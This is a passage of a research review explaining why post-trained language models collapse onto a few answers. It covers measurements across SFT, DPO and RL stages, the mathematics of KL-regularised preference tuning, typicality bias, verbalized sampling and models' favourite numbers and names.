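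Setting α to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the released tuned model, and 1.25 makes the change a quarter larger than the developer's. Every version received the same three examples. The table gives the average TV for the SFT update of OLMo 2 and for the whole post-training update of Qwen2.5-7B.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, SFT only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
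| Qwen2.5, all post-training | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Applying more of the update generally made sampling worse, even though the prompt stayed the same. For OLMo 2, the prompt format seems to make almost no difference, since the SFT model's total variation distance (TV) was 0.317 with the examples and 0.321 with the usual chat prompt. For Qwen, the figures were 0.459 and 0.540, which suggests that about a quarter of the original gap between the base and tuned models came from the prompt and the rest from the weights.

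The average probability of Qwen's most likely answer rose from 0.85 at α = 1 to 0.95 at α = 1.25. The versions at α = 1.25 need some caution, since nobody trained a model with those weights and they might work badly. But that should make their answers more erratic, and Qwen's became more concentrated.

Jang and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 after each stage of its training. The average TV was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SFT and DPO added nearly equal amounts, 0.085 and 0.090, and the final stage added 0.031. Only the base model had the example prompt, so a change of prompt can't explain the increases from DPO and reinforcement learning. However, each stage started from the previous stage's model, so the figures don't show what DPO would do if applied directly to the base model.

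Further training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the same base model trained on trillions more tokens of non-instruction data. Its average TV was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the original base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version. This suggests that training a model to respond to instructions causes the concentration, though it doesn't show which part of that training is responsible.

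### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Tuned models still have accurate information about the distributions they fail to sample from. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one draw per call from their five target distributions, its average total variation distance was 0.52. When they asked for 20 draws in one reply, or for the probability of each option, it was 0.03. Warning the model about its bias or asking it to reason step by step left the single-draw distance between 0.43 and 0.52.

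Matching a target distribution is easier in a list than in a single draw because the model can balance each new item against the earlier ones. For an even choice from 1 to 5, the total variation distance (TV) from the target was 0.60 with a list of one, 0.24 with two and zero with five. When Jang and colleagues repeated the request for 20 draws, the lists were in nearly the same order each time, so GPT-4o was writing out a sequence with the right proportions instead of making 20 random draws. A request for a single draw gives the model no earlier items to balance against, so it can return the same first choice every time.

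The same problem affected the step-by-step reasoning. One prompt told GPT-4o to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and then convert it into an answer. For a 70/30 split between A and B, a number below 0.70 means A. GPT-4o's numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. When the task was to choose from 1 to 5 with equal probability, GPT-4o gave the answer that corresponded to its random number only 37.5% of the time.

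Stating the probabilities in the prompt made the concentration worse in one test. Without them, GPT-4o's logit for A was 6.5 nats higher than for B. When the prompt said A should have a probability of 70%, the gap grew to 14.75 nats. When the prompt assigned the 70% to B instead, GPT-4o returned B in all 200 calls. It seems to have used the instruction to identify the most likely answer and then given that answer every time.

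Llama's base model could already describe the targets fairly well. Its lists of 20 had total variation distances from the targets of 0.01 to 0.17, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for the tuned version. Post-training therefore mainly changed how the model gives a single answer and left its knowledge of the alternatives intact.

The gap also appears in questions a researcher might actually ask. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer opinion-survey questions as people of different ages, incomes and political affiliations. For 57% of the person-question pairs they repeated, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls. The combined answers had an average TV of 0.46 from those of real respondents, compared with 0.22 when GPT-4o estimated the distribution directly. Varying the wording and option order between calls reduced the 0.46 to 0.36.

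### When stories lose their variety

For stories, the evidence points more clearly to SFT. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 saved versions of the 7B model OLMo 3. Its developers trained two main lines from one base model. Think models write out their reasoning, and Instruct models answer directly. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Another program converted the meaning of each answer into a list of numbers and calculated the average distance between answers to the same prompt. A distance near 0 indicates that the answers have nearly the same meaning. The table gives the average distances for story prompts.

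| Stage | Think line | Instruct line |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| After SFT | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| After DPO | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.199 | 0.202 |

SFT accounts for 88% of the total fall in story diversity in the Think line. The Instruct line started from the Think model that had already been through SFT, so its own round of SFT raised story diversity from 0.240 to 0.276. DPO and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.202.

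Across all 15 tasks in the study, including summaries, code and mathematics, preference tuning had a larger role in the Instruct line than in the Think line. Compared with the base model, the Think line lost 62% of its diversity at SFT and another 4% at DPO, while the Instruct line lost 38% at SFT and another 23% at DPO. The Think line therefore had less diversity left to lose when DPO began. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the contrast to the SFT data, which came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, for the Think line and from a wider range of sources for the Instruct line.

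Six further versions skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Their stories were about as varied as the base model's, with distances between 0.523 and 0.546. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make stories more alike. But it didn't noticeably improve them either, since an AI judge preferred them to the base model's stories only about half the time. A reward that favoured particular kinds of story might have had a different effect.

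Some of the base model's variety may come from stories that ramble or ignore the prompt. The AI judge preferred the final Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost diversity came from the tuned models making fewer mistakes. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but less than 10% remained on one coding test. The same check isn't possible for stories because they have no correct answer.

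*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) on stories that began "Once upon a time". The base models continued those four words, while the tuned models were asked for a story that opened with them. Another model labelled each story's main character, location, genre and five other features. The average entropy of these labels measured how much the stories varied.

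Stories became more varied with model size among base models but less varied among tuned models, so the repetition probably doesn't come from a lack of knowledge about possible characters and places. The tuned models' stories remained less varied than the base models' even when the tuned models brainstormed ideas first, or wrote several stories in one conversation and were told to make them different.

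None of these studies reports how often a base model uses a particular favourite, and a search found no published count of Elara, Elias or lighthouses in stories by base models. Springer and colleagues labelled names and locations but report only the average entropy over all eight features. Researchers could count these favourites in stories by OLMo 3, whose saved versions are public. The favourites might not become common at the same training stage that overall diversity falls. SFT could reduce the range of stories before later training makes the lighthouse a favourite, because the core words that Hamilton and Mimno identified are more common in OLMo 3's DPO data than in its SFT data.

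### The dispute over SFT and preference tuning

Mistral-7B is the usual counterexample to the claim that preference tuning causes the collapse. It apparently had no RLHF, yet its average TV rose more in Jang and colleagues' tests than that of Llama-3.1-8B, which did have RLHF. This argument assumes that the public description of Mistral's training is complete. OLMo 2 is stronger evidence because its developers released a version from before DPO, and that version's TV had already risen.

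Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers from existing chat models can pass on the effects of those models' preference tuning, as may have happened with text-davinci-002. So even when a model's skew grows during SFT, it may have originated in the preference tuning of another model.

Springer and colleagues argue that variety falls because the SFT examples cover a narrow range. In their training runs, models that fitted the SFT data more closely wrote less varied text, and adding more examples reduced the variety further. They then trained models with labels for the topic and other content placed before each pre-training document. During SFT, these models learned how to write a response for a given set of labels, but the training did not change which labels they tended to choose. In 2.5-billion-parameter models, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between an ordinary SFT model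 and the base model. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from SFT changing what models write about, which is separate from teaching them how to write a good response.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, argue that SFT has no built-in tendency towards either concentration or variety. They measure diversity by collision probability, applied here to pairs of answers to the same prompt. If p is the target distribution, q the model's distribution after training and C the collision probability, then

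average C(q) − C(p) = variance + Σ b(i)² + 2 Σ p(i)b(i)

The average is over repeated training runs, b(i) is the average error in the probability of answer i, and the variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ between runs. The variance and the squared errors can only add to concentration, but the last term can be negative. Suppose the target is 70/30 and the model learns 50/50 in every run. The variance is zero, the squared errors add up to 0.08 and the last term is −0.16. The collision probability falls from 0.58 to 0.50, so the model's answers are more varied than the target.

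Skobelev and colleagues found that models can be either less or more varied than people. They tested four small Gemma and Qwen models. Before any further training, three of them gave matching answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming problems, which were scored by the similarity of the solutions, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. They also proved that the difference in collision probability between the model and its target can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, which measures how poorly the model's probabilities fit the target. A model that fits its data closely enough must therefore match their diversity.

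Skobelev and colleagues show that SFT can increase diversity when the examples come from a varied group of people. This is consistent with Springer and colleagues' findings, since in both cases the model moves towards the range of answers in its training data. The models that Skobelev and colleagues call "base models" had already been instruction-tuned, so their results don't show that models fresh from pre-training are too varied.

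Preference tuning further concentrated OLMo 2's outputs after SFT. West and Potts found the same pattern in the Tulu models, which became more predictable in both games after DPO. Preference tuning had only a small effect in OLMo 3's Think line, possibly only because SFT had already removed most of the variety. DPO always followed SFT in these comparisons, so the share of the concentration attributed to each stage depends partly on their order. To separate their effects, researchers would need to apply DPO directly to a base model and compare the result with that of SFT on the same prompts.

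## How preference training concentrates probability on a few answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) concentrated the answers of OLMo 2 and the Tulu models, and DPO concentrated them further. This is partly because the mathematics of preference tuning can turn a very slight preference between two answers into near certainty.

### The objective and its solution

Preference tuning starts from a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. For a fixed prompt, let π_ref(y) be the reference model's probability for answer y, π(y) the probability under the model in training, and r(y) the reward, or score, for that answer. Training looks for the model that maximises

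J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that divergence. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) treats this objective as the common target of proximal policy optimization, DPO and a newer method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one prompt and makes the above-average ones more probable.

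A short rearrangement gives the best possible model. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The expression in the inner brackets does not add up to 1 over all answers, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total, Z, makes it one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence from π to π*. Training can't change the first term, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Under π*, each answer's probability is its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the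 prior and the rewards as evidence about what people want.

DPO never computes a reward, but it aims at the same optimum. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the method begins by solving the last formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

It then assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference in reward:

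P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving a formula with only the two models' probabilities. DPO adjusts the model being trained to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under this formula.

DPO would arrive at π* if it had unlimited comparisons covering every answer and the annotators fit the Bradley–Terry model. Real datasets contain only a few answers per prompt and provide no direct information about the rest. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, leaves open how well DPO generalises beyond its training data compared with an explicit reward model.

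### From slight preferences to large odds

Z also cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared under the optimum:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If two answers have equal rewards, the last factor is 1, so at the optimum their odds are the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. But even a small difference in reward can change the odds a lot. At β = 0.05, for example, a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by e², or about 7.4.

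Suppose the reference model chooses each number from 1 to 10 with equal probability, and 7 scores 0.1 higher than the other nine numbers, which all score the same. The table gives the optimum for several values of β.

| β | Odds of 7 against any one other number | Probability of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

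The gap would have to be about 5.7 times β to reach the 97% that Jang and colleagues measured in GPT-4o. With no penalty, the best model always returns the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. If several answers tie for the top score, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good, so the objective does not favour variety. Korbak calls the loss of variety under unpenalised training "distribution collapse".

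A reward gap means little without a scale, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The Bradley–Terry model provides a scale, on which a gap of 0.1 means that annotators prefer the better answer 52.5% of the time. Preference tuning multiplies the reference odds by the annotators' odds raised to the power 1/β. If annotators prefer one answer to another 60% of the time, their odds are 1.5, and at β = 0.1 the model's odds change by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The change matches the annotators' own odds only at β = 1. A model can therefore collapse even if annotators are almost evenly divided between the answers.

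If the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum under a KL penalty does too, but that probability can be so small that the answer almost never appears. In the last row of the table, each number other than 7 has a probability of about 0.00005. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but its proof shows only that no answer's probability falls to zero.

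### Typicality bias

Many answers to a request such as "Write a story" are about equally good, so it is not obvious why some would earn more reward than others. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that annotators have a typicality bias, meaning they prefer familiar text to less familiar text of the same quality. The paper bases this on psychological findings that people come to like what they have often seen and tend to judge statements as more truthful when they are easy to process.

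Zhang and colleagues use a base model's log-probability as the measure of familiarity and write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α is the strength of the bias. They also include a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and therefore cancels. Putting this reward into the solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

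where ∝ means "equal after rescaling". Among answers of equal quality the last factor is constant, so the optimum is the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes this power greater than 1 and sharpens the distribution.

If α is four times β, the exponent is 5. Among three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.01, the first starts out 1.25 times as likely as the second and 10 times as likely as the third. Sharpening raises these ratios to 1.25⁵, or about 3.05, and 10⁵, or 100,000. For single-token answers, an exponent of 5 has the same effect as running the reference model at a temperature of 0.2.

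Sharpening always shifts probability toward the answers that the reference model already favoured. An arbitrary quirk in a reward model could concentrate probability just as much on an answer that the reference model did not favour, so the amount of concentration alone is not evidence of typicality bias. It also matters whether the tuned model concentrates on answers that base models already favoured.

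### Evidence for the bias

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for both correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more typical answer, the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability, also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with the base version of GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.42 to 1.47. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

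The link between typicality and ratings is well established in this dataset, but some of the estimated α could reflect a reasonable preference for better text rather than bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or grammar, and a clumsy answer is usually less probable as well as less helpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that good human writing isn't the most predictable kind, but that text sampled to be improbable is often defective.

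The estimate also can't be put directly into the sharpening formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If every answer has n tokens, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(nβ). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.03 for a 200-token answer.

The effect on long answers is still large, because small differences per token add up. If one answer is one standard deviation more typical than another, training at β = 0.1 would multiply its odds over the other by 1.42¹⁰, or about 33. The larger exponent would apply to names and numbers only if annotators were equally biased when judging one-word answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not estimate α separately for those.

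They also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred answer was more probable in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. These datasets mostly lack separate correctness ratings, so annotators may simply have preferred correct answers. One of them, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgements instead of people's.

AI judges may have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, which found that AI judges seem to prefer their own writing because they prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper's main finding is that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable text when it acts as a judge. If so, replacing an older AI judge with a more heavily tuned one would not necessarily strengthen the bias.

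Mozo Quesada and colleagues call typicality bias a root cause of mode collapse, but Zhang and colleagues also tested the Tulu 3 models, and their results suggest that it is only one of several causes. On a task of continuing poems, the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4% for diversity of meaning. The score fell to 20.8% after SFT, then roughly halved to 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the total fall therefore came before the model had trained on any preference pairs.

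### Asking for answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues used their theory to design verbalized sampling, a way of prompting that recovers some of the lost variety. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke.

They argue that a collapsed model returns its most likely reply to any prompt, so the user should ask for a reply that contains variety. The most likely reply to "Tell me a joke" is one joke. If the user asks for a list, the most likely reply is one particular list, and choosing from it at random gives each entry an equal chance. If the user also asks for probabilities, the reply can describe an uneven distribution, including the one the model had before tuning. The accompanying proof shows that such a reply is possible, but not that a model will write one or that its stated probabilities will be accurate.

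The table compares a direct request, a request for a list and verbalized sampling. The dice result is the KL divergence from an even distribution, so lower is better. The next row gives the share of all valid answers that appeared in 100 replies to questions such as "Name a US state". In the last three rows, people rated how much the two texts in each pair differed, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Test | Direct | List | Verbalized sampling |
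|---|---|---|---|
| Dice rolls, divergence | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| Valid answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Poems (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes (Qwen3-235B) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For dice, factual questions and jokes, most of the improvement comes from asking for a list, and the probabilities add little. The probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories, though each of those ratings comes from only 30 pairs of texts.

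*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for probabilities helped little on simple questions. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the valid ones when asked only for all answers, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% without probabilities and 93.8% with them.

Stated probabilities have a clearer advantage when the right distribution is uneven. Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 to name US states and compared the results with how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The stated probabilities had a KL divergence of 0.12 to 0.13 from the web frequencies, compared with 0.44 for lists, which gave every state equal weight. Direct requests mostly returned a few states, such as California and Texas. Web frequencies only roughly approximate a base model's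 answers, because people mention states for many reasons besides being asked to name one.

In the Tulu test, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity after DPO, while direct requests kept 23.8%, so the tuned model could still produce much of the original variety. In one published example, the model was asked directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" and wrote three in which a character named Elara vanishes and leaves a man behind. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's email, the last star in the universe and the death of a DJ. Zhang and colleagues selected these stories as illustrations, so they don't show how often the method avoids the name Elara.

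### Why perfect optimisation can still produce one answer

Typicality bias is in the data, but the training objective can favour a narrow set of answers even without it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) finds that, under common settings, even a perfectly trained model often has one dominant answer, so better optimisation would not restore variety.

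The usual KL penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the model's own answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a model flexible enough to represent several peaks can match π* in full under reverse KL, so whether it keeps several peaks depends on whether π* has them. Many researchers still blame the direction of the KL divergence, and textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode seeking", but that description applies to simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, which settle on one peak and ignore the others when fitted this way.

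Under two common conditions, π* has only one high-probability answer. The first is a weak penalty with varying rewards. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. The second is equal rewards with very unequal reference probabilities. A program that checks mathematics usually gives every correct answer a reward of 1, so a correct solution that was rare in the reference model stays rare relative to a common one. Neither weakening the penalty nor switching to forward KL helps in that case.

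If the less likely answer has the higher reward, a particular β will make the two equally probable. The condition is

r(b) − r(a) = β log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b))

In one simulation, two answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 in the reference model. The formula predicts that they are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. As predicted, the answer with the higher reference probability was more likely at β = 0.15, and the one with the higher reward was more likely at β = 0.10. With many answers, a single β will rarely make them all equally likely.

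GX-Chen and colleagues therefore changed the reward instead. Their method, MARA, picks the most probable of the good answers, z, as an anchor and gives every answer y above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

Good answers that were less probable under the reference model get a larger bonus. The bonus exactly cancels the difference in reference probability, so all the good answers are equally likely at the optimum.

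In a test on open-ended chat requests with the small model Qwen3-1.7B, MARA averaged 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for two standard methods. The largest difference is only about two standard errors. Diversity of meaning did not improve and remained below that of the model before training.

### What the theory leaves out

Real training stops long before the optimum, so no model reaches odds of e¹⁰⁰. How much a released model concentrates probability therefore depends on how and for how long its developer trained it, as well as on β.

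Another experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that the course of training can affect which answer a model settles on, even when the rewards are equal. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to return a random 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. At the optimum, the odds between the two numbers would be the same as before training. Yet across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model returning only one number. It was usually 1, which the starting model already favoured, but some runs settled on 2, which the optimum can't explain. In many runs with MARA, the model returned the two numbers about equally often.

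A simplified model of training suggests why probability concentrates on a few answers. Suppose each answer y has its own logit and there is no penalty. A small training step then changes each logit in proportion to π(y) × (r(y) − average reward), where π(y) is the answer's probability and r(y) is its reward. Suppose the model returns 1 with probability 0.6, 2 with probability 0.3 and a badly formatted answer otherwise. If 1 and 2 each earn a reward of 1 and a badly formatted answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.9. The logit for 1 then rises by 0.06 units and the logit for 2 by only 0.03, even though both answers earn the same reward, because each change is weighted by how often the model produces the answer.

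In this simplified model, the gap stops widening once every answer has the right format. But real training uses a limited sample of answers at each step, so one number can also become more likely by chance, and a number that disappears from the samples can no longer be rewarded. That could explain the runs that ended on 2.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure toward a few answers to the maximisation of average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that common outcomes lose their advantage. A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, instead attributes the collapse to update rules that can keep reinforcing the same action, and proposes a rule that gives each action only a finite amount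 of reinforcement.

The choice of reference model also changes the sharpening formula. Zhang and colleagues use one distribution, π_ref, both for the text that annotators find typical and for the starting point of preference tuning. In practice, the base model is the better measure of typical text, while the KL penalty usually refers to the SFT model. Keeping the two separate gives

π*(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) × π_base(y)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

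Suppose the odds of a lighthouse over a harbour are 1.25 to 1 in the base model and 4 to 1 after SFT, and α is again four times β. For equally good stories, the optimum has odds of 4 × 1.25⁴, or about 10 to 1. If the SFT model filled both roles, the odds would be 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. The simple formula can therefore greatly overstate the effect of preference tuning when SFT has already narrowed the choices. A strong penalty doesn't restore the base model's variety, because it holds the model close to the SFT distribution.

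## Why particular names, numbers and settings win

### Whether tuning sharpens an existing favourite

Sharpening a distribution makes its most likely answer more likely without changing which answer that is. If sharpening alone decided the favourites, every tuned model would have the same favourite as its base model. Ansari recorded the most likely integer from 1 to 30 before and after tuning for the same 15 pairs of models. The table also gives the probability of 17, which would be 3.3% in a fair draw.

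| Model | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned | Probability of 17, base | Probability of 17, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 17 | 19.9% | 95.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 17 | 17 | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15 | 15 | 4.5% | 6.8% |
| gemma-3-4b | 5 | 17 | 3.1% | 99.96% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 17 | 6.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 17 | 4.3% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 17 | 7.6% | 23.3% |
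| OLMo-2-7B | 19 | 17 | 3.8% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 14 | 3.5% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 14 | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17 | 14 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 | 15 | 17.8% | 0.04% |
| gemma-3-1b | 30 | 15 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17 | 23 | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17 | 25 | 8.4% | 3.5% |

The favourite stayed the same in only three pairs. Randomly shuffling the tuned favourites among the base models would produce about 3.5 matches on average, because 17 and 15 are common in both columns. The base model's favourite therefore did not help predict the tuned model's. Tuned models favoured 17 less often when their base model had favoured it (two out of six) than when it hadn't (five out of nine), though these counts are too small to mean much.

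Tuning can greatly change which numbers a model favors. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 more than five times the probability it would have in a uniform choice, but the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 99.3%. In the base version of gemma-3-4b, 5 was about twice as likely as 17. Sharpening that distribution by raising its probabilities to any power above 1 would have widened the gap, yet the tuned version nearly always returned 17.

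Sharpening could also act on each token separately, as lowering the temperature does. In a model that writes numbers digit by digit, this can change the favourite. Suppose a model gives 5 a probability of 0.06 and every other number from 1 to 30 about 0.032. Eleven of those numbers begin with 1, so the first digit is six times as likely to be 1 as 5. Raising the first-digit probabilities to the power 5 makes 1 about 7,400 times as likely as 5, so the model almost never answers 5, even though it was the most likely complete answer. This might explain why the two Gemma models stopped favouring 5 and 30. It doesn't explain a change from 17 to 15. Both numbers begin with 1, so sharpening each digit would preserve their order unless the model was much less likely to stop after one of them. In six of the 12 pairs whose favourite changed, the old and new favourites both begin with 1.

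Some of the 12 changes in favourite may come from the prompt, which would weaken them as evidence against sharpening. The base and tuned models received different prompts, and even a smaller difference can change a favourite. When Ansari did not start the reply with "Answer: ", the tuned Qwen3-1.7B favoured 12 instead of 15, with a probability of 81%. The format doesn't always matter, since gemma-3-4b favoured 17 in both formats.

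Many of the base favourites also had very small leads, so almost any influence could decide which number wins. In OLMo-2-7B, 19 had a probability of 4.5% and 17 had 3.8%. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.017 in favour of 17 would cancel that lead. That gap corresponds to annotators preferring 17 to 19 in 50.4% of comparisons.

A more serious objection is that preference tuning usually starts from the SFT model. SFT may have moved Qwen3-1.7B's favourite from 17 to 15 before later training sharpened it. Ansari's data can't rule this out, though the saved versions of OLMo 2 would allow a test. But if the objection is right, sharpening explains only why the favourite became so dominant, and something in the SFT data or the rewards must still explain why it was 15.

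Sharpening better explains the numbers models pick from short ranges. From 1 to 5, most tuned models favoured 3, as did 13 of the 16 base models. From 1 to 10, most tuned models favoured 7, as did 11 of the 16 base models.

### Human habits in the training text

Base models learn from text that people wrote, so they should show human habits before any tuning. As expected, most base models favour the number 7, which was people's most common answer in Kubovy and Psotka's surveys. Base models also partly avoid the endpoints of the range, as Kubovy and Psotka suggested people do.

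Round numbers don't fit this explanation, because only the tuned models avoided them. Base models returned odd multiples of 5 more often than a fair draw would, by 10% to 41% depending on the range. People may well avoid round numbers too, as the YouTube survey suggests. But if the models learned this habit from people, they did not show it after pre-training alone, at least not with Ansari's prompt.

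Ansari suggests that post-training data may reflect people's habits in choosing numbers, but did not test this. Ansari also says that none of the models' post-training data is public. This seems to be a mistake, because the Allen Institute published the data for OLMo 2, one of the models. Researchers could search that data for requests for random numbers and check whether the answers show these habits.

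The larger numbers that models favour don't closely match human choices either. When choosing a random number from 1 to 20, the tuned models mostly favoured 14 or 13. Only two of the 33 conditions favoured 17, with probabilities of 13% and 21%. Yet 17 is popularly believed to be the most common "random" number in that range, so it should have been the models' favourite if they had learned this from text. From 1 to 100, the models' favourite was 42, which stood out in Nelson's survey when people named their favourite number but not when they chose a random one.

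Common human usage doesn't explain which names models favour. Liam and Olivia were again the most popular baby names in the United States in 2025, according to AARP's *Most Popular Baby Names 2025*, but neither is among the names that dominate generated stories. Baby names are an imperfect comparison because most characters are adults, but Elara, one of the models' favourites, is also almost absent from the contemporary novels that Hamilton and Mimno searched.

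Parents had started choosing the name Elara before chatbots became popular. Nameberry lists 32 American girls given the name in 2015, 177 in 2022 and 275 in 2025. The name evidently appeals to people, and models could have learned that preference from discussions of baby names. But even in 2025 only about one girl in 5,800 was named Elara, while the name appears in 13.1% of the stories Hamilton and Mimno collected.

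### Rewards for looking random, original or safe

Preference tuning could favour an answer because of how it looks. A judge comparing two replies to a request for a random number can't tell which one the model drew at random, but might still think that 73 looks more random than 50. If so, tuned models should avoid numbers with an obvious reason behind them, and avoid rounder numbers more strongly.

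Ansari's results fit this prediction for round numbers. In the range 1 to 30, the median share of probability on multiples of 10, relative to a fair draw, fell by a factor of 19 between the base and tuned models. For other multiples of 5, it fell by a factor of only 2.3. The difference is also clear in the range 1 to 100, which contains more numbers of both kinds.

This preference, combined with sharpening, could explain why the most common favourite changes after training on some ranges. Among base models, the most common favourite was 15 on the range 1 to 20 and 50 on the range 1 to 100, where 42 came second. If training penalised round numbers and sharpened what was left, 50 would drop out and 42 could take its place, as it did. But the evidence is thin, because only four base models favoured 50 and three favoured 42.

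Tuned models don't avoid the middle of the range, although a preference for random-looking numbers should steer them away from such an obvious choice. Ansari compared the probability of the middle integer that isn't a multiple of 5, such as 16 for the range 1 to 30, with those of the other interior integers that aren't multiples of 5. In the median tuned condition, the middle integer was more likely than about half of the others. The preference also can't explain why one model chooses 14 and another 17, since neither is round. Ansari did not test for this preference directly by having reward models score different numbers.

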